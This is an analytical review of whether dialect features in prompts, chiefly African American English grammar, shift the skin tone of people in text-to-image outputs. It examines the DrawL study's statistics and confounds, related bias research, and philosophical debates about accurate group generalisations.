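# When Dialect Changes the Images a Model Generates: Unfair Bias or Legitimate Sensitivity to Context

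## Dialects, image generators and what it means for outputs to shift

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Prompts leave most of a picture undescribed, and the model fills in the rest, including what any people in it look like. Small differences in wording can affect what it fills in. In *DrawL*, Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues (2024) changed the grammar of prompts in minor ways typical of African American English (AAE) and found that the people in the resulting images had darker skin overall. They left open whether this should be regarded as harmful, expected or even desirable.

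### What a dialect is

Linguists use "dialect" for any variety of a language that belongs to a group of speakers, such as Bostonian or Appalachian English. They may also call a social group's variety a sociolect and an ethnic group's variety an ethnolect. Williams and colleagues class AAE as all three. In this sense everybody speaks a dialect. The most socially favoured variety in the United States is called Mainstream American English (MAE) or, in some sources, Standard American English. "Mainstream" refers to its social standing, not its correctness.

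In everyday use, "dialect" is a less neutral word and often means a faulty version of the real language. Linguists reject this view. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise the variety that many of its African American students spoke and to take it into account when teaching them Standard English. During the public argument that followed, the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), declared the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and called labels such as "lazy" and "broken English" incorrect and demeaning. It added that people distinguish languages from dialects mostly on social and political grounds. For example, varieties of Chinese are called dialects although their speakers cannot understand one another, while Swedish and Norwegian are called separate languages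 although their speakers generally can.

The case for treating all dialects as fully formed depends on what "grammar" means. ORAAL, a University of Oregon resource on African American Language (another name for AAE), distinguishes prescriptive grammar, the rules that schools teach and enforce, from descriptive grammar, the rules that linguists infer from how people talk. "He the store go to" breaks the descriptive rules of mainstream English, since no native speaker would say it. AAE also has descriptive rules, by which its speakers accept some sentences and reject others.

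AAE speakers sometimes drop "is", as in "she fun" or "Sue runnin", which linguists call the null copula. The omission follows a pattern, though an outsider might mistake it for carelessness. Speakers almost always keep "I'm" and "it's", according to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages. Someone leaving out words at random would drop those too.

Habitual "be" has a meaning that MAE needs an extra word to express. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. Its use is also restricted. In an example from APiCS Online, speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", meaning that such pools are usually there, but reject the same sentence about one particular pool, because a pool doesn't move and so its being there cannot recur. A third marker, "done", presents an event as complete, so "Bruce done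 left" means he has already gone.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes AAE speakers as predominantly, though not exclusively, African American, and notes that the dialect varies by region and generation. Some people grow up with it, while others learn it as a second variety or use it only with people they are close to. Other dialects share some of its features. According to lists that Williams and colleagues compiled from a world atlas of English, habitual "be" is common in Irish English, the dropped "is" in colloquial Singapore English, and the double negative in Appalachian English. A single feature is therefore weak evidence of a speaker's ethnicity, and even weaker evidence of anyone's skin tone.

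Dialects differ in vocabulary too. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) contains several thousand prompts built around such differences. An eggplant is a "brinjal" in Indian English, a red packet is an "ang pow" in Singaporean English, and in AAE sneakers are "kicks" and a car is a "whip". "Brinjal" may be unfamiliar to an image generator, while "whip" has a familiar mainstream meaning that is wrong in this context. Differences in pronunciation appear in a typed prompt only through spellings such as "sittin'".

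### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model has two main parts, a text encoder and an image generator. The encoder cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers usually train the encoder separately and leave it fixed while they train the generator. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how encoders have changed. Early systems used one called CLIP, later ones added larger language models such as T5, and FLUX.2 (2025) uses a general-purpose large language model.

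The generator is typically a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned images and adjust a network until it can predict the noise. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. At each step the network computes ε(xₜ, t, c), an estimate of the noise in the current image xₜ at step t, given the encoded prompt c. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) examined a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that took 28 such steps. Because the network uses c at every step, a change in wording can affect the image at any of them.

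Spingarn and colleagues offer indirect evidence that even a word as slight as "is" could matter to such a system. They replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with an average of that word's embeddings from unrelated sentences where it stood in the same position. This erased what the encoder had captured about how the words relate to one another and left just the words and their order. Three recent models still produced pictures about as good, and as faithful to the prompt, as before. The experiment did not involve dialect, but it suggests that the images depend mostly on individual words and their positions. Dialect grammar changes both, since dropping an "is" removes a word and moves every later word up a place.

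Some systems rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator. In *Lens* (2026), a language model turns the user's prompt into a precise description of one scene and is allowed to add reasonable visual details. Such a rewriter could remove a dialect feature, or it could respond to the dialect by adding a detail the user never mentioned. Findings about a generator alone may therefore not apply to a product built around it.

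The same prompt gives different images when the random starting noise differs, as the textbook *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so each prompt can produce a range of images, some likelier than others. In symbols, the model draws an image x from a conditional distribution p(x | c). In practice, a prompt's output distribution is how often each kind of image appears when someone runs that prompt many times.

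### How much a prompt leaves open

Williams and colleagues use the prompt "A doctor about to perform a surgery" to show how little a user needs to specify. The prompt doesn't give the doctor's age, sex, skin tone or build, or say whether there is a mask, what the operating theatre looks like, or who else is in the room. To produce a photorealistic picture, the model has to choose nearly all of these. An underspecified prompt is one that leaves visible features for the model to fill in, and in practice almost every prompt does. Even "capital letter a" leaves out the colour; in an example from Yamamoto and colleagues, the letter came out dark green.

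They also trained a second model to answer questions about the final picture using the generator's internal activity partway through generation. Among features the prompt had not mentioned, layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable early on, while clothing, hair and colours became much more readable later. So the unstated parts of a picture seem to take shape gradually and at different stages.

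*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes diffusion models as using the initial noise to infer attributes that the prompt leaves unstated. This explains why one run gives a young doctor and the next an old one, but how often each appears depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of the commercial generators Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, uses the term "demographic defaults" for the gender and skin tone that a model supplies when the user describes a person neutrally. Here, the default distribution is the mix of people that a model shows for an MAE prompt that does not mention their appearance.

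Describing one feature in a prompt can also change another. *TrueSkin* (2025) reports that FLUX.1-dev tended to generate deeper skin tones when a prompt mentioned braided hair, even if the only skin tone in the prompt was "pale". It would therefore not be surprising if phrasing also affected skin tone when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### Two meanings of "shift"

To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers write pairs of prompts that are meant to have the same meaning, one in MAE and one in another dialect. Williams and colleagues paired "A person with a pig who is real cute" with "A person with a pig who real cute", and changed or deleted at most two words per prompt. Zhou and colleagues had two speakers of the relevant dialect check each pair for matching meaning and for ambiguity, which removed 35.9% of the prompts they had generated.

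A dialect shift is the difference between the output distributions of two paired prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the MAE prompt about the doctor yields a dark-skinned doctor in 150 of 1,000 images and its AAE partner does so in 400. The shift on that feature is 25 percentage points. Comparing one image from each prompt would show almost nothing, because two runs of the same prompt also differ. Researchers can instead generate many images from each prompt, or they can start both prompts from identical noise, as *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) did. Both methods measure the size and direction of a shift, but they can't determine which distribution is better.

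Williams and colleagues call their result a distribution shift, but machine-learning researchers already use that term for a change in the data between training and deployment, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then tested on drawings of dogs, which it will probably get wrong. A dialect shift is a change in a model's outputs rather than its inputs, so using the same term for both can cause confusion.

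The two can occur together. If AAE is rare in a model's training captions, an AAE prompt is unlike the training data, and the images may change as a result. But neither implies the other. A model might handle unfamiliar grammar well and produce the same mix of people as before. A model trained on many AAE captions might shift more strongly, because it had learned what the people in the accompanying pictures tend to look like. Adding dialect data to the training set could therefore plausibly reduce misunderstanding, but it is uncertain whether it would reduce dialect shift.

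### Four changes that dialect can cause

Dialect can make a model misinterpret a request. Zhou and colleagues found that FLUX.1 [dev] failed to produce a "brinjal", and that DALL-E Mini, given "A man driving his whip", failed to interpret "whip" as "car" even though "driving" makes the meaning clear. Anyone would call these results errors, because the user didn't get what they asked for.

A model can also understand the request but show different people when the dialect changes. The image still shows a doctor about to operate, but the likelihood of the doctor having a particular skin tone or gender has changed. The *DrawL* result is a shift of this kind. A test of accuracy would not detect it, because nothing in the picture contradicts the prompt.

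The model may also show people differently by changing their surroundings, dress or role. The best-known example uses an explicit label rather than dialect. Bianchi and colleagues, whose work Williams and colleagues build on, found that Stable Diffusion drew a mud hut with a straw roof for "an African man and his house" and an upper-middle-class home for "an American man and his house." This shows that a model can associate a setting with a group. Whether dialect alone has the same effect requires separate evidence, because a model can change people's skin tone without changing their circumstances.

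Finally, a safety filter may block the request before the generator draws anything. Kim and colleagues ran harmless prompts, including one describing an unmade bed with a laptop on it, through NSFW-T, an open-source text filter, in Standard American English and five other dialects. The filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the standard versions, 32.4% of the AAE versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English versions. Random typos that moved the encoded prompt as far as dialect did barely changed the rate, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the difference. The effect varied by dialect and filter. The rate for Indian English was about the same as for Standard American English, the rate for Jamaican English was lower, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in any variety. A language model translated the prompts into dialect and no native speakers checked them,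 so the exact figures may not hold for prompts people actually type.

These changes need different measurements, and one change can hide another. If "whip" produces a man holding a leather whip, a count of skin tones will include his complexion but won't reveal the mistake. If a filter blocks the prompt, there is no image to count.

The dispute is mainly about the people in the picture, and Williams and colleagues describe three views of the shift. The first is that it is expected, because people caption pictures in their own variety of English, and a model trained on those captions will associate the variety with the people who use it. The second is that it can be desirable, because someone who writes in AAE may find a picture of a fellow speaker more relatable and trust the system more. The third is that it is harmful, because a model that tends not to show darker-skinned people unless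 the prompt is in dialect erases them from other pictures and ties them to the stereotypes attached to the dialect.

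## How dialect changes the people in generated images

The claim that dialect changes the skin tone of people in generated images rests mainly on one experiment, which Williams and colleagues published in 2024. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022 that is very old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment can show that an image generator once responded to dialect in this way, but not whether current ones do.

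### Identity words and foreign letters

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Stable Diffusion was prompted for photos of men of different nationalities with their cars, the American's car was new and shiny, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. Prompts meant to counter a stereotype often failed. For example, "a white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin. Prompts with no identity word also gave skewed results. An automated classifier labeled 99% of the faces generated for "software developer" as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States.

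Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tested a much smaller cue by replacing one letter of a prompt with a near-identical letter from another script. When the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" came from the Korean or Arabic script, DALL-E 2 drew women with facial features, clothes and jewellery stereotypical of the matching culture. They traced the effect to the text encoder, CLIP, which gives letters from different scripts distinct embeddings. Retraining only the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat the look-alikes as Latin letters removed nearly all of the effect and left image quality about the same. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant link between scripts and cultures, even without this retraining.

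Williams and colleagues wanted a cue that people actually type. English speakers rarely put a Cyrillic letter in a prompt, and the letter is a fairly open sign of foreign origin. Many people leave out "is" when they write, and the omission doesn't describe anyone's appearance. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also relies on CLIP, so a dialect shift could arise in the encoder as well, but Williams and colleagues did not test where it arises.

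### How the experiment worked

The authors took nine grammatical features that are common in AAE from a world atlas of English. Three of them are the dropped "is", habitual "be" and completive "done". The others are:

- "finna", a contraction of "fixing to", which means "about to"
- the double modal, which puts two verbs such as "should" and "ought to" together
- negative concord, better known as the double negative
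- invariant "don't", where MAE has "doesn't"
- "ain't" for "isn't" and similar forms
- quotative "all", which introduces speech, as in "she is all, 'let's go'"

They predicted that AAE prompts would produce darker-skinned people, because AAE speakers are probably darker-skinned on average than MAE speakers.

The prompts were based on ones that employees of an industry partner had typed while testing an internal image model. Many of these did not mention people, so the authors rewrote them. For example, "A never ending meeting" became "A person attending a meeting that won't ever end", and the AAE version ends with "won't never end". The lead author, a native speaker of both AAE and MAE, edited the prompts himself. He notes that they reflect his own variety of AAE, which may differ from the AAE spoken in other regions.

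This gave 607 pairs. Each pair had three versions, about "a man", "a woman" and "a person", for 1,821 pairs in total. With four images per prompt, there were 7,284 images for each dialect and 14,568 overall. The authors meant each AAE prompt to differ from its partner in only one feature. They did not measure the combined effect of several features, which someone writing naturally in AAE might use at once.

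An automatic classifier then scored the skin of every person in every image on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The scale measures colour and does not assign anyone to a race. The older Fitzpatrick scale, originally developed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, has six types and separates darker tones poorly.

### What Cramér's V measures

Williams and colleagues report their results as Cramér's V, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly two sets of categories go together. Here the categories are the two dialects and the ten skin tones. A smaller, invented example shows the calculation:

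| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE prompt | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AAE prompt | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If dialect made no difference, we would expect 70 lighter and 30 darker people in both rows. Every cell is 10 away from that. The chi-squared statistic squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = 10²/70 + 10²/30 + 10²/70 + 10²/30 ≈ 9.52

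V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people counted and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With n = 200 and k = 2, V is about 0.22. The authors call a V between 0.1 and 0.2 weak, 0.2 to 0.4 moderate, 0.4 to 0.6 relatively strong and 0.6 to 0.8 strong. So a "moderate" effect can mean that the number of darker-skinned people doubled, as it did here.

V does not show the direction of a difference. If the two rows of the table were swapped, so that the AAE prompt produced the lighter-skinned people, V would still be 0.22. To see the direction, readers need the counts, which are in the paper's histograms.

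V also does not depend on the order of the categories. If every person from the MAE prompts scored 3 and every person from the AAE prompts scored 4, V would be 1, although the difference would be hard to see. It would also be 1 if the AAE scores were all 10. A high V therefore means that the two sets of images are easy to tell apart by tone, but not necessarily that one is much darker. The paper does not give an average tone for either dialect, so it is hard to say how many steps on the Monk scale the tone typically shifts.

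### Results for each feature

With all nine features together, V was 0.272, and the AAE prompts gave darker people overall. The features differed a lot:

| Feature | Example | All prompts | "A man" | "A woman" | "A person" | Direction, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finna" | "who finna break" | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.594 | Darker |
| Completive "done" | "that done climbed" | 0.437 | 0.502 | 0.428 | 0.446 | Darker |
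| Habitual "be" | "who be camping" | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.463 | 0.472 | Darker |
| Dropped "is" | "who real cute" | 0.247 | 0.205 | 0.288 | 0.283 | Darker |
| "Ain't" | "ain't quite right" | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.276 | Lighter |
| Quotative "all" | "and is all" | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.259 | Not stated |
| Negative concord | "won't never end" | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.246 | 0.220 | Darker |
| Double modal | "should ought to" | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.243 | 0.194 | Lighter |
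| Invariant "don't" | "it don't look like" | 0.105 | 0.149 | 0.214 | 0.124 | Unclear |
| All features | | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.251 | Darker |

The direction for invariant "don't" is unclear because the authors describe it as darker in one passage and lighter in another.

"Finna" had by far the largest effect, with a V of 0.73. In a table with two skin categories, that could correspond to the darker-skinned share rising from about 14% to about 86%. But "finna" also looks the least like a grammatical feature. Although the paper calls its changes "syntax-only", "finna" is a distinctive word that MAE lacks, so a model could learn what tends to appear with it, as with any other word. The results for "be" and "done" are better evidence about grammar, because both are common words in MAE and they shifted skin tones when they appeared where AAE speakers would use them.

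The authors also suggest that the model may be less sensitive to small changes in wording when it draws men. Only four of the nine features reach 0.2 for men, compared with eight for women and seven for "a person". But the overall figure is higher for men than for "a person", and "finna" and "done" had their strongest effects on men. The suggestion depends on the features with weaker effects, which chance could most easily produce.

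### How much could be chance

When there is no real association, V tends to be larger in smaller samples, although Williams and colleagues chose it over a significance test because, they write, sample size does not affect it. Two batches of images from the same prompt will rarely have identical counts, and since V can't be negative, any chance difference raises it above zero. With two dialects and ten tones, chance alone gives a V of roughly √(9/n).

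The paper does not report how many pairs were written for each feature. If the 607 pairs divide equally among the nine features and each image shows one person, each feature has about 540 images in a single gender column and 1,620 in the column for all prompts. Chance alone would then give a V of roughly 0.13 in a single gender column and 0.07 in the column for all prompts. So the values of 0.132, 0.136 and 0.139 in the columns for men and women are about what we would expect if dialect had no effect.

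The results in the column for all prompts are probably less reliable than they look, because this calculation treats every image as independent. Four images from one prompt probably resemble one another, and the three gender versions of a prompt share nearly all their words. In the worst case, those twelve images would carry no more information than one, which would leave about 135 independent images per feature and raise the chance level to about 0.26. The true level is between 0.07 and 0.26, so the results for the five features below 0.2 are doubtful, and there is some doubt about the dropped "is".

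The results for "finna", "done" and "be" are well above even the worst-case chance level. So is the overall result of 0.272, for which the chance level is about 0.02, or 0.09 in the worst case.

This affects how seriously to take the two features that shifted skin tones lighter, the double modal and "ain't". The authors' explanation is that the model associates a feature with everyone who uses it, and many users of these two are white. Both features are pervasive in Ozark English, spoken in parts of Arkansas and Missouri where 90.8% of people are non-Hispanic white, and in Southeast American English, where the figure is about 60%.

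The idea is reasonable, but the paper's appendix is evidence against it. It lists completive "done" and the class of verbs that includes "finna" as common in Ozark and Appalachian English too, and these two features darkened skin tones the most. A figure of 60% is also close to the share for the whole country. White speakers may use "done" and "finna" less often than "ain't", but the paper gives no frequencies to show this. The double modal may not need explaining, since its V is only 0.139 and its direction reversed for men.

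### Whether dialect was the cause

A shift too large to be chance could still have a cause other than dialect, because some prompt pairs differ in more than the feature they test. In the printed example for invariant "don't", "they know what they are doing" becomes "she knows what she is doing", so only the AAE prompt refers to a woman. That difference alone could affect skin tone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that women scored darker than men in images from two commercial generators, possibly because the models often gave women blush and warm make-up.

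Not every pair contains the mistake. In one example from Williams and colleagues' public dataset, "They put sunglasses on their cat" becomes "They done put sunglasses on their cat", and the pronouns stay the same. Anyone could use the dataset to count how many pairs have the problem. The printed "finna" pair has a different problem, because it replaces "is about to" with "finna" and so also drops "is". Dropping "is" here is natural in AAE, but the strongest result may therefore combine the effects of two features.

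A more serious weakness is that Williams and colleagues had no control for rewording, since they compared MAE prompts with AAE prompts but not with slightly different MAE prompts. Ordinary synonyms can also change the people in an image. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, which used 400 images per prompt and model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image gave an average Monk score of 4.16 for "a human being" and 5.14 for "a person". With GPT Image 1.5, skin tone changed little, but the share of men fell from 99.2% for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone". These models were different from the ones Williams and colleagues tested, and the prompts changed the word for the person, which the dialect pairs mostly kept the same. Still, some of the shift that Williams and colleagues measured could come from rewording itself rather than from dialect.

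The direction of the results is some evidence that the model isn't just reacting to odd wording. Arbitrary rewording should make people lighter about as often as darker, but the four largest shifts were all towards darker skin, as predicted. If each direction were a coin toss, all four would go darker one time in sixteen. This favours a real dialect effect but isn't conclusive. A better test would copy the control that Kim and colleagues used for safety filters, with typos that change the encoded prompt as much as dialect does. If AAE changed skin tone and the typos didn't, general sensitivity to odd wording would be an unlikely explanation.

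The classifier scored skin as it appeared in the picture, which depends on the light. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, so that study corrected the colours of each image before measuring. *TrueSkin* also lists snow and night scenes among the prompt details that can influence skin tone. Williams and colleagues describe no correction for lighting, and no check of the classifier against human judgements of these images. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same scene, so lighting would matter only if dialect itself changed it. Nobody has ruled this out, and AAE prompts might, for example, give darker, moodier photographs.

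### The claim about gender

In their abstract, Williams and colleagues write that small changes in grammar shift both the skin tone and the gender of the people in the images, but they measured only skin tone. They varied gender in the prompts, writing "a man", "a woman" or "a person", and did not record the gender of the people who appeared. The "a person" prompts were the natural place to look for a shift in gender because they left it unspecified, but the researchers report only skin tone for those too.

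They measured whether the skin-tone shift depends on the gender named in the prompt, which can't show whether an AAE prompt for "a person" produces more men or more women than its MAE partner. The claim might still be true. A gender shift from dialect would not be surprising given how far a synonym moved the gender balance in GPT Image 1.5, and the existing images would be enough to test for one in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

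### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest studies cover either dialect or skin tone, but not both. Zhou and colleagues tested dialect on 17 models, but measured how well the images matched the request. Kim and colleagues returned to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2026 and found that dialect barely changed how toxic its images were. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) studied skin tone in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, but used occupation and income as cues.

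*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* comes closest to providing a baseline for such a test. In January 2026, an automatic classifier labelled as white more than 96% of the people that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 generated for neutral MAE prompts. This default leaves plenty of room for a shift towards darker skin, and even a small shift should be easy to detect.

The result may not hold for newer generators, which use different encoders, or for products that rewrite the prompt first. A repeat of the study would need to test the generator with and without prompt rewriting. The prompts are public, sorted by grammatical feature and by gender.

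## The view that the shift is expected and not in itself unfair

If AAE prompts do make an image generator draw darker-skinned people, on one view this is no stranger than a model adding snow when a prompt mentions skis. The model has learned which pictures go with which words. If most photographs with "finna" in the caption show people with darker skin, the word is evidence about the skin tone of the people in the photograph.

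### The training-data argument

Williams and colleagues set out this argument for Stable Diffusion, which was trained partly on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images and captions from the web. Its sources include blogs and Reddit, where people write much as they talk and probably caption their pictures in their own dialect. A model trained on those captions may link the dialect to the appearance of the people who speak it. On this reading, one could see the effect as "neither creating nor amplifying any societal harm", though Williams and colleagues also describe harms it might cause.

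The argument doesn't need AAE captions to be common. It needs them to accompany some pictures more often than others, as Bayes' theorem shows:

odds of darker skin, given the feature = overall odds of darker skin × (rate of the feature in captions of darker-skinned people ÷ its rate in captions of lighter-skinned people)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pictures show darker-skinned people, or odds of 1 to 4. A dialect feature appears in 3 of every 10,000 captions for those pictures and 1 of every 10,000 captions for pictures of lighter-skinned people. Among pictures with the feature, the odds are then 3 to 4, so about 43% show darker-skinned people. A model that ignored the feature would waste information. But most pictures with the feature would still show lighter-skinned people, so a model that always generated a darker-skinned person whenever the feature appeared would also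 be wrong.

Sociolinguistics supports the idea that the form of a sentence has meaning beyond what the sentence refers to. The linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein argued that forms "index", or point to, their social context in layers. A form may at first just be more common in one group. People then notice the pattern, attach qualities such as toughness or friendliness to the form, and use it to claim those qualities or to make fun of them. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert added that a single form has a field of related meanings, and that context determines which one comes across. "Ain't" can suggest one thing in a country song and another in a protest slogan.

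A generator that ignored dialect would therefore miss something that human readers notice. But Silverstein's second layer is a problem for this argument, because some captions with AAE features come from outsiders who are joking or imitating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that other groups can mimic the dialect. A model trained on such captions may learn other people's ideas about AAE speakers along with facts about them.

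### What is known about the captions

Williams and colleagues assume that people caption pictures in dialect. They cite research on informal writing online, but they did not count AAE features in LAION-5B or check which pictures those features appear with.

The assumption may be wrong. LAION's creators collected alt text, not the comments that people post with their photographs. Alt text is a description in a web page's code that screen readers use and that browsers display when an image fails to load. Much of it comes from shops, news sites and automatic tools, so it probably contains less dialect than a Reddit post.

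Filtering may have further reduced the number of AAE captions in the training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned mainly from captions that an automatic detector had labelled as English. According to Williams and colleagues, an earlier survey found that off-the-shelf language tools recognised social media posts by Black Americans as English less often than similar posts by white Americans. A detector with this fault would discard some AAE captions. A toxicity filter might discard others, since several studies have found that hate-speech detectors flag AAE more often than MAE.

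Filtering makes AAE captions rarer, but it doesn't necessarily change the ratio in the formula. If a filter removed AAE captions regardless of who was in the picture, the correlation would remain. But the model would have fewer examples to learn it from, so a few unusual sources, such as memes or song lyrics, could have a large influence.

A full count of LAION might still not reveal where the shift came from, because CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text that OpenAI has not released. Newer generators also complicate the argument, because developers often replace web captions with descriptions written by another model. OpenAI did this for 95% of the captions it used to train DALL-E 3 in 2023. Such descriptions presumably contain very little AAE. A newer model could still pick up an association through a text encoder trained on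 ordinary web pages, but that association would be between AAE and other words, so the argument about photographs and their captions would not explain it.

### From explanation to justification

If people do caption pictures in dialect, that would help explain the shift, but it would not show that the shift is acceptable. "Expected" can mean that a result was predictable or that it is as it should be, and the training-data argument supports only the first meaning.

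Everything a trained model produces has some explanation in its training. Stable Diffusion drew a mud hut for "an African man and his house", presumably because it was trained on web pictures of huts with "African" in their captions. If that kind of explanation were enough to excuse the dialect shift, it would also excuse the hut.

Someone who wants to defend the shift but not the hut could appeal to accuracy. A hut is a poor guide to how people in Africa live, while darker skin may be a good guide to who speaks AAE. This is a better defence, and "neither creating nor amplifying" seems to depend on it, because a model can only avoid amplifying a correlation if it reproduces it at its real strength. It also raises the question, much debated by philosophers, of whether an accurate generalisation about a group can still wrong someone.

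### Whether an accurate generalisation can wrong someone

The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black and very few of its members were, so statistics supported her guess that he was an attendant. Most people still think she did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about what.

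Basu, in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, considers a "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs fit the evidence in a society shaped by racism. In Basu's example, which Gardiner retells in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, a waiter called Spencer reads that Black diners tip less on average. He predicts that a Black diner, Jamal, will tip less than average, and he is right. Basu holds that Spencer still wrongs Jamal, because moral norms govern beliefs as well as actions. One of Basu's reasons is that the statistics may themselves result from racism, in which case a responsible person would look for more evidence. Another is that it is wrong to treat people as things to study and predict. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens with an everyday example of the error, in which a diner at a conference takes another guest for a waiter.

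Moss (2018) proposed a moral "rule of consideration", under which we should keep in mind that a person may differ from other members of their group. Someone who judges a person from statistics alone breaks the rule by ignoring this possibility, and may break it even by concluding only that something is "probably" true of them. The rule is controversial, and Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's theory of legal proof depends on it and that we should reject the theory.

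Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, distinguishes thinking a claim is likely from accepting it, which means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. Bolinger allows that statistics about a group can sometimes justify high confidence in a claim. But accepting the claim on statistics alone is justified only if the remaining doubt makes no difference to what it is best to do.

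Suppose the woman was 95% sure that Franklin was an attendant. Handing him the coat check gains her a small convenience, b, if she is right and does some harm, c, if she is wrong. She should do it only if 0.95b is greater than 0.05c, which means the harm must be less than 19 times the convenience. The harm of a single awkward moment might be that small. But Bolinger replies that many people make the same mistake about the same group. Together, these mistakes deprive its members of authority and opportunities, and anyone who knows this has a stronger reason not to add to them. The total harm is therefore large enough to outweigh getting a coat a little sooner.

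Another of Bolinger's examples shows why the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. A bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to make the company pay on that basis alone. But if two companies ran equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was Blue Bus's, it seems acceptable to make Blue Bus pay. The market-share figure is more reliable than the witness, but a court that relied on it would make Blue Bus pay for every unexplained accident, whereas the witness's mistakes would not all fall on one company.

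Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that an accurate statistic can still mislead someone who applies it to cases it doesn't cover, and that this fault need not involve morality. For example, a person may know the correct crime rates for two groups but believe the difference is innate, when it results from poverty and exclusion. They will then expect the same difference where those conditions are absent.

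Gardiner defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence and other matters bearing on truth determine whether a belief is justified. On this view, Franklin's case doesn't show that morality raises the standard of evidence, because the woman failed to meet the ordinary standard. She relied on Franklin's race and ignored better evidence, namely that he was eighty years old and, unlike all the attendants, wasn't wearing a uniform.

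Many similar beliefs are also stronger than the statistics justify. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we can conclude that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not that it definitely was. People exaggerate differences between groups, too. So few people of any race commit robbery that we can infer almost nothing about a particular man from even a real difference in rates.

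Gardiner also argues that letting morality affect justification has odd results. Moss accepts that we may believe a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes. Because of racism in the justice system, brown eyes are more common in prison, so the same belief about a random prisoner is even better supported. But being a prisoner is morally sensitive, so the better-supported belief would count as less justified. We may also need group statistics to recognise injustice. Part of the wrong done to a Black prisoner may be that being Black made prison more likely.

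Gardiner's reply is convincing about the Cosmos Club, where the woman overlooked the obvious. Spencer is a harder case if he concludes only that Jamal will *probably* tip less. Gardiner doubts that his evidence would support even this, and adds that the moral character of such a belief depends on his related beliefs, such as whether he attributes low tips to low wages and local custom or to stinginess. Gardiner also holds that tracking the truth accurately cannot be morally wrong, which Basu denies.

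### Applying the debate to a model without beliefs

An image generator has no beliefs, and the doctor it draws doesn't exist, so nobody is misjudged as Franklin was unless the picture amounts to a guess about the user. The woman could have corrected her mistake by looking at Franklin's clothes, but an imaginary doctor has no true skin tone to check. The arguments therefore apply more to the pattern across many pictures, and to the developers who decide whether to leave that pattern alone, than to any single picture.

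If the wrong lies in a belief, a generator can't wrong anyone the way Spencer does. But Basu's point about where the evidence comes from still applies to developers. Suppose photographs of Black surgeons are scarce because hospitals and medical schools excluded Black people. A model that copied their frequency perfectly would reproduce the effects of that exclusion. For Basu, the model's accuracy would not settle whether the developers had done enough.

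Moss's rule suggests that the results for an AAE prompt should stay varied. Only a set of images can show that AAE speakers differ from one another.

Bolinger's distinction fits generators well, because an output distribution resembles a degree of confidence. If the evidence supports a figure of 43% and the model draws darker-skinned people in 43% of its images, the other possibilities remain open. If it draws them in nearly every image, it in effect treats a 43% probability as certainty. Repeated errors are also a bigger concern for a generator than for one guest at a club, because a popular model responds to a huge number of prompts and its mistakes may all go in the same direction, like those of a court that always held Blue Bus liable.

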